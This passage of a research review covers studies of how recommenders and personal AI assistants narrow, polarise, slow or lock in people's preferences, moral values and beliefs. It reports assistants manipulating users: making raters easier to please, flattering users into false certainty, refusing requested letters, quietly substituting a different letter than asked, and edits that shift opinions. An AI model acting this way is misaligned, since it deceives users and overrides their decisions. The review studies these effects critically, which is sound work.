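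Shoppers' recommendations also became more alike in the office data. Yang and colleagues measure this by the overlap between two shoppers' lists, where 0.25 means that two lists of five share two products. By the last cycle, the overlap was 0.223 with SASRec and 0.138 with Mamba4Rec, but lower with the generative systems, at 0.108 for TIGER and 0.064 for OneRec. In the toy data, TIGER also had the lowest overlap (0.014), but OneRec had the highest (0.057), slightly above SASRec (0.050).

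Attention also shifted towards a small set of popular products under all four systems. This was measured on a scale where 0 means that all products get equal exposure and values near 1 mean that a few get almost all of it. SASRec's score rose from 0.598 to 0.907 on the toy data, and TIGER's from 0.933 to 0.970. In TIGER, the ten most common opening codes accounted for 27% of office recommendations at the start and almost 87% at the end. TIGER still recommended different products, but they came from far fewer regions of the catalogue.

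These figures describe what shoppers saw, not how their preferences changed. Yang and colleagues ran each configuration once, did not calibrate the simulated shoppers against real behaviour, and compared the recommenders with one another instead of with a random feed. The study is better evidence of which designs cause faster narrowing than of how much narrowing to expect.

Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *EchoTrace*, retrained recommenders over five periods without simulating users' minds, and counted whatever the system recommended as consumed. On a standard set of film ratings, a recommender built on a language model gradually sorted users into two groups, and the distance between the groups in its internal representation grew from 3.73 to 9.29, although their tastes in film genres were almost identical. A conventional recommender showed little or no such trend. In 86% to 92% of cases, the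 item in a user's history that got the most weight was one the system had added.

A model can therefore come to treat people as divided when they are not. Including real choices helped. When half of each user's new history came from what the person had actually watched, the share fell to between 45% and 65%, and the recommender's accuracy improved over the five periods instead of declining. Real users presumably fall somewhere between these two settings. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models this mix in a simulation of two years of monthly retraining, where users follow the recommender with a fixed probability and otherwise choose for themselves.

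### People who argue with each other

In all of these simulations, users affect one another only through the recommender, if at all. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who talk to one another. Its network has 100 agents, each with a degree of stubbornness and an opinion on remote work between −1 and +1. At each of 200 steps, one agent writes a post and its readers revise their opinions. A language model generates both the post and the revisions. The recommender either adds new connections at the start or shows each post to a few extra readers.

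Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues measured polarisation as the variance of opinions, which would be 1 if half the population sat at each extreme. It averaged 0.64 without a recommender. The four kinds of recommendation they tried raised it by between 0.05 and 0.12, and all four increases were statistically significant over ten runs. But agents also read more posts when they had a recommender. When the researchers stopped each run at the same number of readings, the averages were only 0.68 to 0.72, with a spread between runs of about 0.15. Some of the increase therefore came from agents reading more posts, regardless of who wrote them.

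This result is compatible with the finding that recommenders make people more alike, because the two studies measure different things. Shoppers can see more of the same products while citizens' views move towards opposite extremes. A population split between two extremes has also lost variety, since few people still hold the views in between.

The language models have tendencies of their own that affect the agents' opinions. After reading a post from the other side, agents moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the model. One model drifted slightly towards the negative end of the scale on average and another towards the positive end, whatever the posts said. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues also gave the agents no memory, so agents could not tire of an argument or remember losing one. The recommenders follow fixed rules and do not retrain, although one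 kind takes account of agents' changing opinions. The simulation therefore tests how recommendation affects a debate, but it includes only part of the feedback loop.

### From tastes to convictions

The incentive that Krueger and colleagues identified carries over to moral values most directly, because it does not depend on what the preferences are about. They note that it can arise whenever developers train on human feedback, since one way to get better ratings is to make the raters easier to please. An assistant rated on its moral advice could improve its ratings either by giving better advice or by shifting its users toward views that its usual advice already satisfies.

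The rules for how preferences change carry over much less well. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users drift towards the preferences they expect to be convenient. Someone who concludes that it is wrong to cage hens may end up with more expensive eggs and awkward family dinners. A model of convenient preferences would make that change unlikely, and would probably understate other inconvenient moral changes too. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, which their simulation leaves out. Krueger and colleagues say that they would not want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence, but their simulation of news readers does not distinguish those changes from ones that come from repetition.

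Jiang and colleagues' main remedy, adding new items, may also be harder to apply to moral disputes. A news site has new stories every day, but a moral dispute can go on for decades with the same few positions. New arguments and cases might serve as new items if the system shows them to people.

The baseline is the hardest part to carry over. Giving one user a random feed estimates that user's natural path only if other people's views don't affect it. In practice, that user would still hear from others whom the system had influenced, as people who never use a chatbot do. To estimate the natural path of a population whose members argue with each other, a researcher would have to give everyone a random feed at once and let them keep arguing.

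## Does an assistant that learns from its users slow their moral change or speed it up?

In July 2026, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a model in which people influence one another and each also has a personal AI assistant. In its no-AI baseline, people still influence one another. Compared with that baseline, an assistant that learns from its user slows the user's moral change, and the delay grows with the assistant's influence. This result follows almost entirely from the assumption that assistants pull users towards their past values. Assistants that anticipated slightly how their users' values would change could speed up moral change in the same population.

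### Three positions and four forces

The model treats a person's values as a point in a space with 60 dimensions. Forty of these matter to everyone, and 20 matter only within the person's own group. Each pair of user and assistant involves three such points:

- V is what the user currently values.
- M is the assistant's picture of what the user values.
- E is the target, meaning the values that would serve the user best under current conditions.

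The target moves when conditions change. If farmers find a cheap way to keep hens without cages, for example, objecting to cages becomes easier to live by, and E shifts in that direction. Users follow the target according to this rule:

V(t+1) = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V) + s(N − V) + noise

Four forces act on the user's values at each step:

- The assistant pulls the user towards its picture of them. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but it measures influence on the user, so "influence strength" is clearer.
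- Experience of the world pulls the user towards the target, with learning weight w.
- Other people pull the user towards N, the average values of the user's neighbours in a social network, with weight s.
- Small random changes stand for the user's own experimentation.

The assistant then moves its picture part of the way towards the user's current values, at learning rate λ:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M + λV

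By default, α and λ are 0.1, and w and s are 0.05. A step has no fixed length in days or years.

M is an average of the user's values over time, weighted toward the most recent. When the user's values are changing, M lags behind them, so the assistant pulls the user back toward their earlier values. Tomašev and colleagues include this force because they expect people to trust an assistant that fits them closely, rely on it more, and so become more open to the values it reflects back. In their model, people's susceptibility is constant and α represents the whole effect.

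### How the delay arises

The standard simulation runs for 10,000 steps while the target drifts by 0.002 per step. Utility is 1 when values match the target exactly and falls towards 0 as the distance d grows, following exp(−2d²). Some utility comes from the user's own actions and some from tasks the assistant carries out according to M. As Tomašev and colleagues raised α, final utility fell and users ended up further from the target.

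The size of the delay follows from a short calculation for a single pair and a target that moves steadily in one direction. After a while, the user and the assistant's picture both move at the target's speed, each some distance behind. With the default values:

1. The picture covers a tenth of its distance to the user at each step. To keep up, it must be ten steps' worth of movement behind.
2. The assistant pulls the user a tenth of the way back towards that picture, which costs the user one step's worth of progress per step.
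3. The user must still advance by one step's worth, so learning has to supply two.
4. Learning covers 5% of the distance to the target at each step. To supply two steps' worth, that distance must be 40 steps.

Without the assistant, learning only has to supply one step's worth, and the user is 20 steps behind. In general, the lag is

(α + λ)/(λw) = 1/w + (α/w) × (1/λ)

where 1/λ is the age of the assistant's picture. At the defaults this is 20 + 2 × 10. An assistant that developers retrained from scratch every 20 steps would have a picture about ten steps old on average, and would cause roughly the same delay.

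| Influence strength α | User's lag behind a moving target | Time to make up 90% of a sudden shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 20 steps | about 46 steps |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | about 98 steps |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | about 287 steps |

Tomašev and colleagues prove that a larger fixed influence α always increases total error, but the harm can still be small. At the default drift speed, a lag of 40 steps is a distance of 0.08, and a user's own utility is 0.987, compared with 0.997 without AI. At α = 0.5, it is 0.891. The 40-step lag applies to change that continues in the same direction for a long time, whereas the target in the simulations also changes direction at random at every step, so much of its movement cancels out.

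A frozen assistant (λ = 0) slows the user's moral change even more. Its model of the user never changes, so its pull grows as the user moves away from the old values. The user stays about w/(α + w) of the way from the old values to the target, and so advances at a third of the target's speed. After 300 steps, the user is about 200 steps behind, and the gap keeps growing.

Real assistants seem to fall between these cases. *DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems on ten synthetic users, each with 15 months of activity in apps such as email and shopping. After six months, the systems scored between 70% and 89% on preferences that had just changed. By the end, two systems that merge new information into old notes had both fallen from 89%, one to 39% and the other to 47%. Two that store new entries alongside old ones had fallen less, one from 88% to 63% and the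 other from 85% to 59%.

These scores suggest that λ may fall as an assistant's record of its user grows, though they do not measure λ itself. Halving λ to 0.05 would raise the lag from 40 steps to 60. Through this effect, an assistant with years of records about a user could slow that user's moral change more than a new assistant could.

### Shocks, trust and flattery

To simulate a sudden change in conditions, Tomašev and colleagues made the target jump by 0.8 and counted the steps until average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer as α rose. It became much slower when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, because the assistant then pulled users strongly toward an out-of-date picture of them.

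Tomašev and colleagues also ran a smaller simulation of 150 steps, in which the target jumped by 1.5 at step 30. Users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while users with α = 0.5 were still far from the target at the end. They describe these slower users as trapped, and use such results to illustrate value lock-in. But they also prove that the effect of any single shock eventually dies away if all the weights are positive. At the default learning rate, a single pair with α = 0.5 would still have 37% of the distance left when the run ended, and would keep closing it. Recovery is slow, but evidence is still moving the user, so this isn't lock-in in the sense used here.

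The simulated users keep using assistants that hold them back, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. Their chance of using an assistant is exp(−5 × (distance between V and M)²), so it depends on how accurate the assistant's picture of them is, not on how far either is behind the target. When the target moves steadily, that picture is ten steps behind the user whatever the value of α. A user 120 steps behind the target is therefore as likely to use the assistant as one 40 steps behind, and at the default drift speed both use it 99.8% of the time.

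In the same equations, the rate of use after the jump of 1.5 falls to a minimum of about 72% for α = 0.1 and about 94% for α = 0.5. The stronger assistant (α = 0.5) keeps its user closer to its picture of them, leaving less of a mismatch for the user to notice.

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts, can hide a mismatch from users. Tomašev and colleagues model it as a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the mismatch users perceive. When the distance between user and picture is 0.5, a user would rely on an honest assistant 29% of the time, compared with 78% for an assistant whose sycophancy is 0.8.

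This part of the model has a gap, however. Use determines how much of the user's utility comes from the assistant's work, but α stays the same however little the person uses it. A user who gave up the assistant would still feel its full pull, and flattery raises use without further slowing the change in anyone's values. Tomašev and colleagues give a more general formula in which the pull depends on use, but don't apply it. With that formula, a user who noticed the problem and stopped could recover as fast as they would without AI, and flattery would matter much more.

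An assistant could also slow its user by controlling what the user sees. In an extension of the model, part of what the user takes to be the outside world is the assistant's picture of the user. When this makes up half of what the user sees, the lag rises from 40 steps to 90. The assistant then both pulls the user back and weakens the learning that would have moved them forward.

### When people and institutions follow one another

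The same paper warns that subcultures could disappear. Suppose one group's target is +1 and another's is −1. If social influence is weak, each group reaches its own target. If it is very strong, both groups converge on 0, which suits neither. In a two-group version of the equations, the groups settle at +1/3 and −1/3 when s and w are equal.

The personal assistants play no part in this result because the targets are fixed, so each assistant's model of its user eventually becomes accurate and the pull disappears. The same loss would happen in the no-AI baseline, so it doesn't count as a distortion by AI. The loss also depends on who listens to whom. In Tomašev and colleagues' simulation, the groups stayed apart when people could reconnect every ten steps to the ten others whose values were closest to their own.

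The social network also affects how much damage out-of-date assistants do. In a random network, giving them to 10% of users makes the population track the target about 10% worse. The damage is greater when a few people have most of the connections and those people have the out-of-date assistants.

Institutions may follow public opinion too. A law on hen cages, for instance, affects how easy it is to live by one's objection to them, and voters influence the law. Tomašev and colleagues let outside conditions push the target forward while average opinion pulls it back towards the population, with strength κ. If people are L steps behind the target, society's speed is

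speed = (outside speed)/(1 + κL)

With κ = 0.05, society moves at 1/2, 1/3 and 1/7 of the outside speed for lags of 20, 40 and 120 steps. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", in which assistants slow people down and people then slow their institutions. Even without AI, society moves at only half the outside speed, so at the default setting the assistants account for the drop from a half to a third.

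A researcher who measured how well people's values fit their institutions could easily miss this stall. When the target moves independently, users with α = 0.5 are 120 units behind it, where a unit is the distance that outside conditions would move the target in one step. When institutions follow opinion, the gap is only about 17 units because the target has slowed down as well, so the fit would look fairly good even though society was hardly changing.

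### Assistants with views of their own

So far, the assistant's only values have been those it learned from its user, but commercial assistants also follow principles their developers choose. Tomašev and colleagues represent these principles as a fixed point, C, that attracts every assistant's picture. If the picture is drawn to C as strongly as to the user, the groups with targets at +1 and −1 end up at +1/2 and −1/2, even if they never meet. With social influence at its default as well, they end up at +1/4 and −1/4. This extra loss of variety is a distortion due to AI, unlike the loss of subcultures described earlier.

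Tomašev and colleagues describe C as pulling users towards one point, not as slowing them down. But their equations imply that if the target keeps moving and developers never revise C, users advance at half the target's speed. If developers instead place C ahead of the population, it pulls users forward until they pass it.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, study a similar pull when an AI system edits what people write to one another. They asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the original meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. Their mathematical model represents this shift as a pull towards an opinion that the AI system treats as neutral. That neutral opinion doesn't depend on what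 the user used to think.

A small bias of this kind can grow as people react to one another's edited posts. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the system moves each post a tenth of the way towards 1, and people give 20% weight to their original opinion and the rest to what they read. The first edit moves a post from 0.5 to 0.55, but under the equations of Tsirtsis and colleagues, opinions settle at 0.64. This would speed up the change at first if the population was going to 1 anyway, but it would be a distortion if the population was going to stay at 0.5.

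### What a speed-up would need

An assistant that learns only from its user can also speed the user up if it forecasts. The following calculation extends Tomašev and colleagues' equations and is not in their paper. Suppose that the assistant notes how its picture is changing, projects that change h steps ahead, and pulls the user towards the result. (Some of the algorithms in the ProgressGym benchmark also extrapolate.) The age of the picture is then effectively 10 − h steps instead of 10, and the lag becomes

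20 + 2 × (10 − h) = 40 − 2h

| Forecast horizon h | Position relative to the target | After a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 steps behind | returns without swinging |
| 10 | 20 steps behind, as without AI | returns without swinging |
| 15 | 10 steps behind | swings that die away |
| 20 | level | swings that die away |
| 22 | 4 steps ahead | swings that die away more slowly |
| 25 or more | never settles | swings that do not die away |

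At h = 10, the forecast equals the user's current values, so the assistant has no effect on them. A speed-up requires a longer horizon, so that the assistant pushes the user further in the direction they have been moving. This is mathematically the same as making α negative. Tomašev and colleagues' proof that influence always hurts covers only positive α, so it doesn't rule out such a speed-up.

The swings begin at a forecast horizon (h) of about 11 steps, so nearly every forecast that beats the no-AI case also makes users overshoot after a disturbance. If the target suddenly stopped, users with h = 20 would keep moving for about 18 steps and end up nine steps' worth of movement past it before turning back.

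Where institutions follow opinion, forecasting can make society change faster than outside conditions alone would make it change. With κ = 0.05, a forecast horizon of 20 steps restores the full speed set by outside conditions, and a horizon of 25 steps doubles it. In this version, the instability begins at 30 steps. The forecast then partly creates the trend it predicts, as in performative prediction.

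### Telling a trend from a fad

A forecasting assistant would extend any recent movement in its user's values, whatever caused it. Suppose the target stays fixed and an advertising campaign suddenly shifts a user's values by one unit in a direction they would not have chosen. The table shows how far the user's values are from the target afterwards.

| Steps after the campaign | No AI | Ordinary assistant (h = 0) | Forecasting assistant (h = 20) |
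|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 1.16 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.13 | −0.34 |

The forecasting assistant strengthens the fad and then pushes the user past the target to the other side. The ordinary assistant's picture of the user is still based on what they valued before the campaign, so at first it brings them back faster than they would return alone. The pull that slows moral progress can therefore protect people from manipulation. By step 50, however, that picture includes some of the fad, and the user is slightly further from the target than someone without an assistant.

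In practice, an assistant would struggle to tell a moral trend from noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analyzed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when the choice was hard.

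Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients, which could reflect considered judgement or fatigue. For others, the changes looked random. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or lapses of attention, but it cannot distinguish the two using choices alone. Comparing a person's answers on two occasions would often suggest a trend where none exists.

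Forecasters in other fields face a similar problem and often use damping, predicting less additional change with each step into the future. In *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, Gardner and McKenzie offer a reason this works well. In their model, a trend continues at each step with probability φ and otherwise gives way to an unrelated one, so it lasts φ/(1 − φ) steps on average.

The same number limits how much change a damped forecast can add. If φ is 0.9, the forecast adds at most nine steps' worth of change, however far ahead it extends, and the assistant cannot do better than the no-AI case. If φ is 0.95, it adds at most 19 steps' worth, which would reduce the lag to two steps and is still below 25, the point of instability. A careful forecasting assistant could therefore speed up moral change only if moral trends usually last longer than the age of its picture, which is ten steps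 here.

A developer could also limit the assistant's influence directly. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences within a given period. These limits could stop a forecast from running away. Whether they would also prevent a stall depends on the baseline. A stalled user has hardly moved from their starting values, so they would not exceed a limit measured from those values, but they would exceed one measured from the path their values would have taken without AI.

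### The remedy in the paper

Tomašev and colleagues suggest making the assistant adaptive instead. When the user is far from the target, α falls, and it returns to its usual level once the user has caught up:

change in α = −ηα × (distance from V to E)² + k(α₀ − α)

Here α₀ is the usual influence strength, while η and k set how quickly the assistant's influence weakens and recovers. In Tomašev and colleagues' simulation of a sudden shift, a fixed α of 0.8 kept the user near the old values, while an adaptive α let the user move away from them. But the assistant's model of the user was still out of date, so when α recovered, the assistant pulled the user part of the way back. Raising λ together with the distance solved this because the model then updated in time. They warn that such rapid adjustments could cause oscillations in practice.

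At best, this remedy removes the delay that the assistant caused. As α approaches 0, the lag approaches 20 steps, the same as without AI. Raising λ to its maximum of 1 while leaving α at 0.1 gives a lag of 22 steps. An adaptive assistant can therefore keep users' moral change from stalling, but it can't speed it up. This makes it a safer choice than a forecasting assistant for developers who don't want to steer their users' values.

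The remedy also requires a measure of how far the user's values are from the target, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would need a proxy for this. Signs of frustration might work, since the assistant only has to estimate the distance, not which values would be better. An assistant that had the target itself could pull its user directly toward it, which would cut the lag to less than seven steps with α = 0.1, but it would also have to decide what people ought to value.

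### Do assistants pull people towards their past?

Tomašev and colleagues' main result nearly restates their assumption about the assistant. If M is an average of the user's past values and the assistant's only influence is to pull the user towards M, the assistant must slow any steady change. The result isn't evidence that assistants behave this way, but the calculation is useful because it gives the size of the slowing effect and shows that it depends on how old the assistant's picture of the user is, as well as on the strength of the pull.

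Tomašev and colleagues give reasons for the assumption. Personalised assistants learn from past conversations, and experiments have found that AI systems can change people's views. They also cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a person whose values change should give some weight to the values of their past, present and expected future selves. An assistant that learns only from past conversations does not take the person's expected future values into account.

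Wei Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested whether an assistant would follow its picture of the user over a new instruction. In simulated conversations, an executive spent ten rounds discussing with the assistant whether removing an employee had been right, then asked for a letter or announcement that went against the position they had reached together. Six language models each had 45 such conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the requested text in 4 of them, Kimi K2.6 in 26, GLM-5 in 34, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1-Pro in 44 each, and GPT-5.5 in all 45. Without the earlier conversation, the five models that Yang retested complied with all 130 requests.

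Some assistants therefore show a pull towards the past and others show almost none, at least when the pull takes the form of withholding a text. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a population in which everyone has the same α is unrealistic. The executive also never explained the change of mind, so some of the resistance may have been reasonable caution.

Yang also ran an experiment with 360 people who had decided, in a fictional scenario, to cancel an investment. When a scripted assistant wrote the cancellation letter as asked, 43% of participants later said they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it. When the assistant quietly wrote a letter suspending the investment instead, the figure was 70%, and 45 of the 60 people in that group sent the assistant's version. They rated this assistant as no more likely to question their decision than the one that complied. The experiment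 covered one business decision in a single session, so it is better evidence that an assistant's draft pulls users toward the choice it contains than of how strong that pull is or how it affects moral values.

Yang contrasts this behaviour with sycophancy, which gives too much weight to what the user says now. An assistant that only agreed with its user's latest opinion would resemble the forecasting assistant at h = 10, which has no effect. If it exaggerated that opinion, it would push the user onwards, like an assistant with a longer horizon. The sign of α therefore remains an open question for each real assistant.

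An assistant may also stall its users' moral change without pulling them anywhere. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) suggests that systems that satisfy current preferences too well could remove the friction that makes people reconsider them. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, this would lower w, the rate at which people learn from the world. Halving w doubles the lag, from 40 to 80 steps at the default α and from 20 to 40 if α is 0. An adaptive α would not help, because this slowdown doesn't come from the assistant's pull.

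### A target that may be wrong

Tomašev and colleagues define better values as values closer to E, so they count any delay in reaching E as a loss. They say this is not an ethical claim, since E stands only for what works under current conditions. They also admit that conditions can change for the worse, as when a society erodes human rights protections, and that the model does not distinguish such a change from a good one. If an assistant slowed a change for the worse, the model would show only a loss of utility.

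Their adaptive remedy has the same problem. Someone who keeps humane values under a cruel regime is far from E and probably suffers for it. The adaptive assistant would treat that distance as a sign that the person's values needed to change, and would stop reinforcing their earlier values just when those values were under the most pressure.

Giving each group a single E also leaves out moral disagreement within the group. Groups can have different local targets in the model, but everyone in a group shares the same one, and some of the values that matter to everyone have one right setting at any time. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) criticise one-size-fits-all approaches to AI alignment in *Societal and technological progress*, and Osindero is a co-author of both papers. If reasonable people can disagree about where their society should go, some will consider a change a speed-up and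 others will consider the same change a distortion.

Tomašev and colleagues list other limits. Every simulated person has an assistant, and all of them respond to it in the same way. Their values change in proportion to the forces on them, so nobody reacts against an argument by moving further away from it. Nobody is born or dies, so the results apply at most to changes within a generation. Over longer periods, young people who start with different values could carry a moral change forward even if assistants kept their elders' values from changing. They could also grow up with assistants that had learned from those elders.

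## Can the loop fix a population on a false belief?

In Tomašev and colleagues' model, evidence keeps changing people's beliefs, however slowly. Qiu and colleagues' lock-in hypothesis, by contrast, is that people and language models that learn from each other will eventually become confident in false beliefs, and that contrary evidence will then barely change those beliefs. The researchers support this hypothesis with a mathematical model, a simulation with language-model agents and an analysis of real ChatGPT conversations. The mathematical model produces lock-in when people and the AI trust each other enough, although the belief they settle on may be close to the truth. The simulation is weaker evidence because it does not include a comparison run without the loop.

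### Counting the same evidence again

The model has N members, one AI adviser and N − 1 people. They all estimate an unknown number, such as the percentage of caged hens with broken bones. At every step, each person takes a new measurement, which equals the true value plus a random error. Each person has a private belief, based only on their own measurements, and a combined belief, which also uses the adviser's output.

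A belief consists of an estimate and a level of confidence, measured as precision (one divided by the variance). Each independent measurement adds the same amount of precision, so confidence can be expressed as a number of measurements. Each person combines their private belief with the adviser's summary and reports the result to the adviser, which pools the reports and broadcasts a new summary. People treat this summary as independent evidence, even though it already includes their own earlier reports.

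Two weights describe how much the parties trust each other. The AI's trust in each person is a, and each person's trust in the AI is b. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and a weight of 0.1 means treating ten measurements' worth as one. Leaving aside any evidence of the adviser's own, the rules are:

person's confidence = own measurements + b × (adviser's confidence)

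adviser's confidence = a × (sum of people's confidence)

Suppose there are only two people, Ann and Ben, and a and b are both 1. Each takes only one measurement. Ann gets 30% and Ben gets 50%.

1. The adviser hears both and reports 40%, with the confidence of two measurements.
2. Ann adds this to her own measurement. She now believes 36.7%, with the confidence of three measurements, and Ben believes 43.3%, also with three.
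3. The adviser pools the new reports and again says 40%, this time with the confidence of six measurements.
4. Ann now believes 38.6% and Ben 41.4%, each with the confidence of seven measurements.

After two rounds, each of them claims seven measurements' worth of evidence, although only two measurements exist. If Ann then took a new measurement, it should count for a third of all the evidence, but after hearing the adviser's next summary, she would give it a weight of one sixteenth.

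### The threshold

Each trip around the loop multiplies the echo of earlier reports by (N − 1)ab, which is 2 for Ann and Ben. If this number is below 1, the echo fades. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially, while people's own evidence grows by only one measurement at a time. Qiu and colleagues therefore find a threshold at

(N − 1)ab = 1

With 100 people and one adviser (N = 101), lock-in requires only that a and b both be slightly above 0.1. It could still happen if people discounted the adviser's stated confidence almost tenfold and the adviser did the same to theirs. Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition.

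They ran 15 simulations at each of three values. At 0.9, the population's belief converged on the truth. At 1.0, it still moved towards the truth, but people became overconfident. At 1.1, every run converged on a false belief. They also proved a version of the result for trust that differs between people and changes slowly.

The printed theorem wrongly states that, above the threshold, the average of a person's own measurements has no chance of converging on the truth. By the law of large numbers, that average converges on the truth whatever the adviser does. The theorem should instead be about how far the combined belief is from the truth, which is the quantity used in the appendix's proof. The proof also makes later evidence lose influence much faster than the model's equations imply. A direct calculation confirms that the conclusion for one adviser and many people holds despite both mistakes.

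### How false is the false belief?

The theorem says that the population will not settle exactly on the truth, but it doesn't say how far away the population will end up. The calculation, which is not in the paper, treats one trip around the loop as a round in which everyone takes one measurement. Write g for (N − 1)ab. When g is above 1, the measurements from round i have this share of the final belief:

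(1 − 1/g) × (1/g)^(i − 1)

The earliest measurements influence the final belief most, and their random errors affect it permanently. But the final belief is still an average over many people and usually over several rounds.

| Loop strength g | Share of the first round | Final belief is as accurate as a fair average of |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 21 rounds |
| 1.5 | 33% | 5 rounds |
| 2 | 50% | 3 rounds |
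| 4 | 75% | 1.7 rounds |

With 100 people and g = 1.1, the final belief is as accurate as one based on 2,100 independent measurements. Someone working alone would need 2,100 rounds to do as well. This adviser would therefore make people's beliefs more accurate than the no-AI baseline for a very long time, even though the outcome qualifies as convergence on a false belief under the theorem. But people would be far too confident. After 100 rounds, each person would be as confident as if they had about 1.5 million measurements, when the whole population had taken 10,000.

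The error can be large if people start out wrong in the same way. Suppose everyone uses a flawed method for the first 50 rounds that finds broken bones in 20% of hens, and better methods then find 80%. With g = 1.1, all the evidence after round 50 has a combined share of less than 1%, so the population settles at about 20.5%. A person without the adviser would have reached 74% by round 500. This is full lock-in, because good evidence keeps arriving but has almost no effect. Shared early mistakes are common in the history of moral views, so this case may matter more than the one with random errors.

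### One hundred agents and an authority

In their simulation, Qiu and colleagues replaced the equations with conversations. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played both the 100 agents and the authority they consulted. The four topics came from *Change My View*, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Two of the topics were whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis.

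In each of 200 rounds, the authority read agents' opinions and stated a view, and the agents then revised theirs. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with an extreme statement at each end. On all four topics, opinions clustered near 0.1 or 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern over eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

The published transcripts show how easily an agent could change its mind. One agent began with the opinion that Ginsburg's pride had cost her her legacy. After seeing that opinion and five from the group, the authority replied that her decision to stay reflected resilience and dedication. The agent, whose instructions gave it "slightly elevated" trust in the authority, then concluded that her resilience justified staying.

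Qiu and colleagues report no version of this simulation without the feedback. They could have used an authority that never saw the agents' opinions, or one that saw only those from the first round. Without such a comparison, several other explanations remain:

- GPT-4.1-Nano may lean towards one side of each topic, and 200 rounds of consultation would give that lean many chances to act.
- The instructions told agents to take an unambiguous stance, which could push them away from the middle.
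- Language models tend to agree with what they have just read, so almost any authority might have united them.

In the Bayesian model, pooling and double counting make people more confident in a belief close to their early average. On the Ginsburg topic, the agents' average belief began close to 0.5 and ended around 0.9, so something besides double counting probably moved it.

In an earlier design by Qiu and colleagues, simulated users consulted an AI tutor and added what they learned to a shared list of statements, which kept only the 100 ranked most important. In two of three runs, a single topic took over the whole list. It was research integrity in one run and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other. When the researchers removed the limit of 100 statements, the lock-in disappeared, so they attributed it mainly to the limit and discarded the design.

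Other work suggests that language-model agents can converge for reasons the Bayesian model leaves out. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), groups that started mostly wrong on factual questions settled on confident wrong answers. Hiding the agents' confidence from one another made no difference, which suggests that they followed the majority. In the Bayesian model, by contrast, growing confidence causes lock-in. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes a design closer to what the lock-in simulation lacked. It has parallel runs under different conditions of influence, and its loop works only through accumulated recommendations.

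The simulation also gave agents no new evidence, so it could show that they converged but not whether their shared opinion would resist a good argument. Qiu and colleagues list new evidence as something for later simulations to add. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) offers some evidence that shared opinions do resist change, finding that an established belief among such agents was harder to dislodge than to prevent.

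### People who are on their guard

People could protect themselves by trusting the adviser less. If b falls far enough, (N − 1)ab drops below 1 and the population converges on the truth. But someone who discounts the adviser also discounts the real evidence that other people have collected. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) finds a similar trade-off for a single worker with an AI assistant, where lower trust reduces the harm from double counting but doesn't correct the mistake.

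It would be better to notice the circularity and subtract it, but this is hard. If each of 100 people asks the adviser for a summary that leaves out their own reports, the loop strength falls only from 1.1 to 1.089, because the other 99 people's reports still contain the adviser's earlier advice. To break the loop, people would have to report only what they had found out for themselves, or the adviser would have to work out which parts of their reports came from its own advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites several experiments in which people made a simpler version of this mistake by treating overlapping sources as independent.

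*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether perfectly rational users could protect themselves from a related loop. Kleiman-Weiner is also an author of the lock-in paper. A simulated user discusses a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, with a chatbot. In each round she voices an opinion, and the chatbot either gives her a randomly chosen relevant fact or flatters her by picking, or inventing, the claim that best supports what she said. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of flattery and counted how often she became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

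This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. With one that always flattered, it happened in half of the conversations if the user did not suspect flattery. Users who knew the chatbot might flatter them, and estimated how often it did as they went, made the error much less often. They still made it significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when the chatbot flattered them 10% to 50% of the time. Above 50%, they increasingly detected the flattery. A chatbot limited to true facts misled these wary users more than one that could make up false ones, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

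This loop runs within one conversation and doesn't pool opinions across a population, so the rates don't apply to the lock-in model. But the result still weakens the objection that alert users would correct for the loop.

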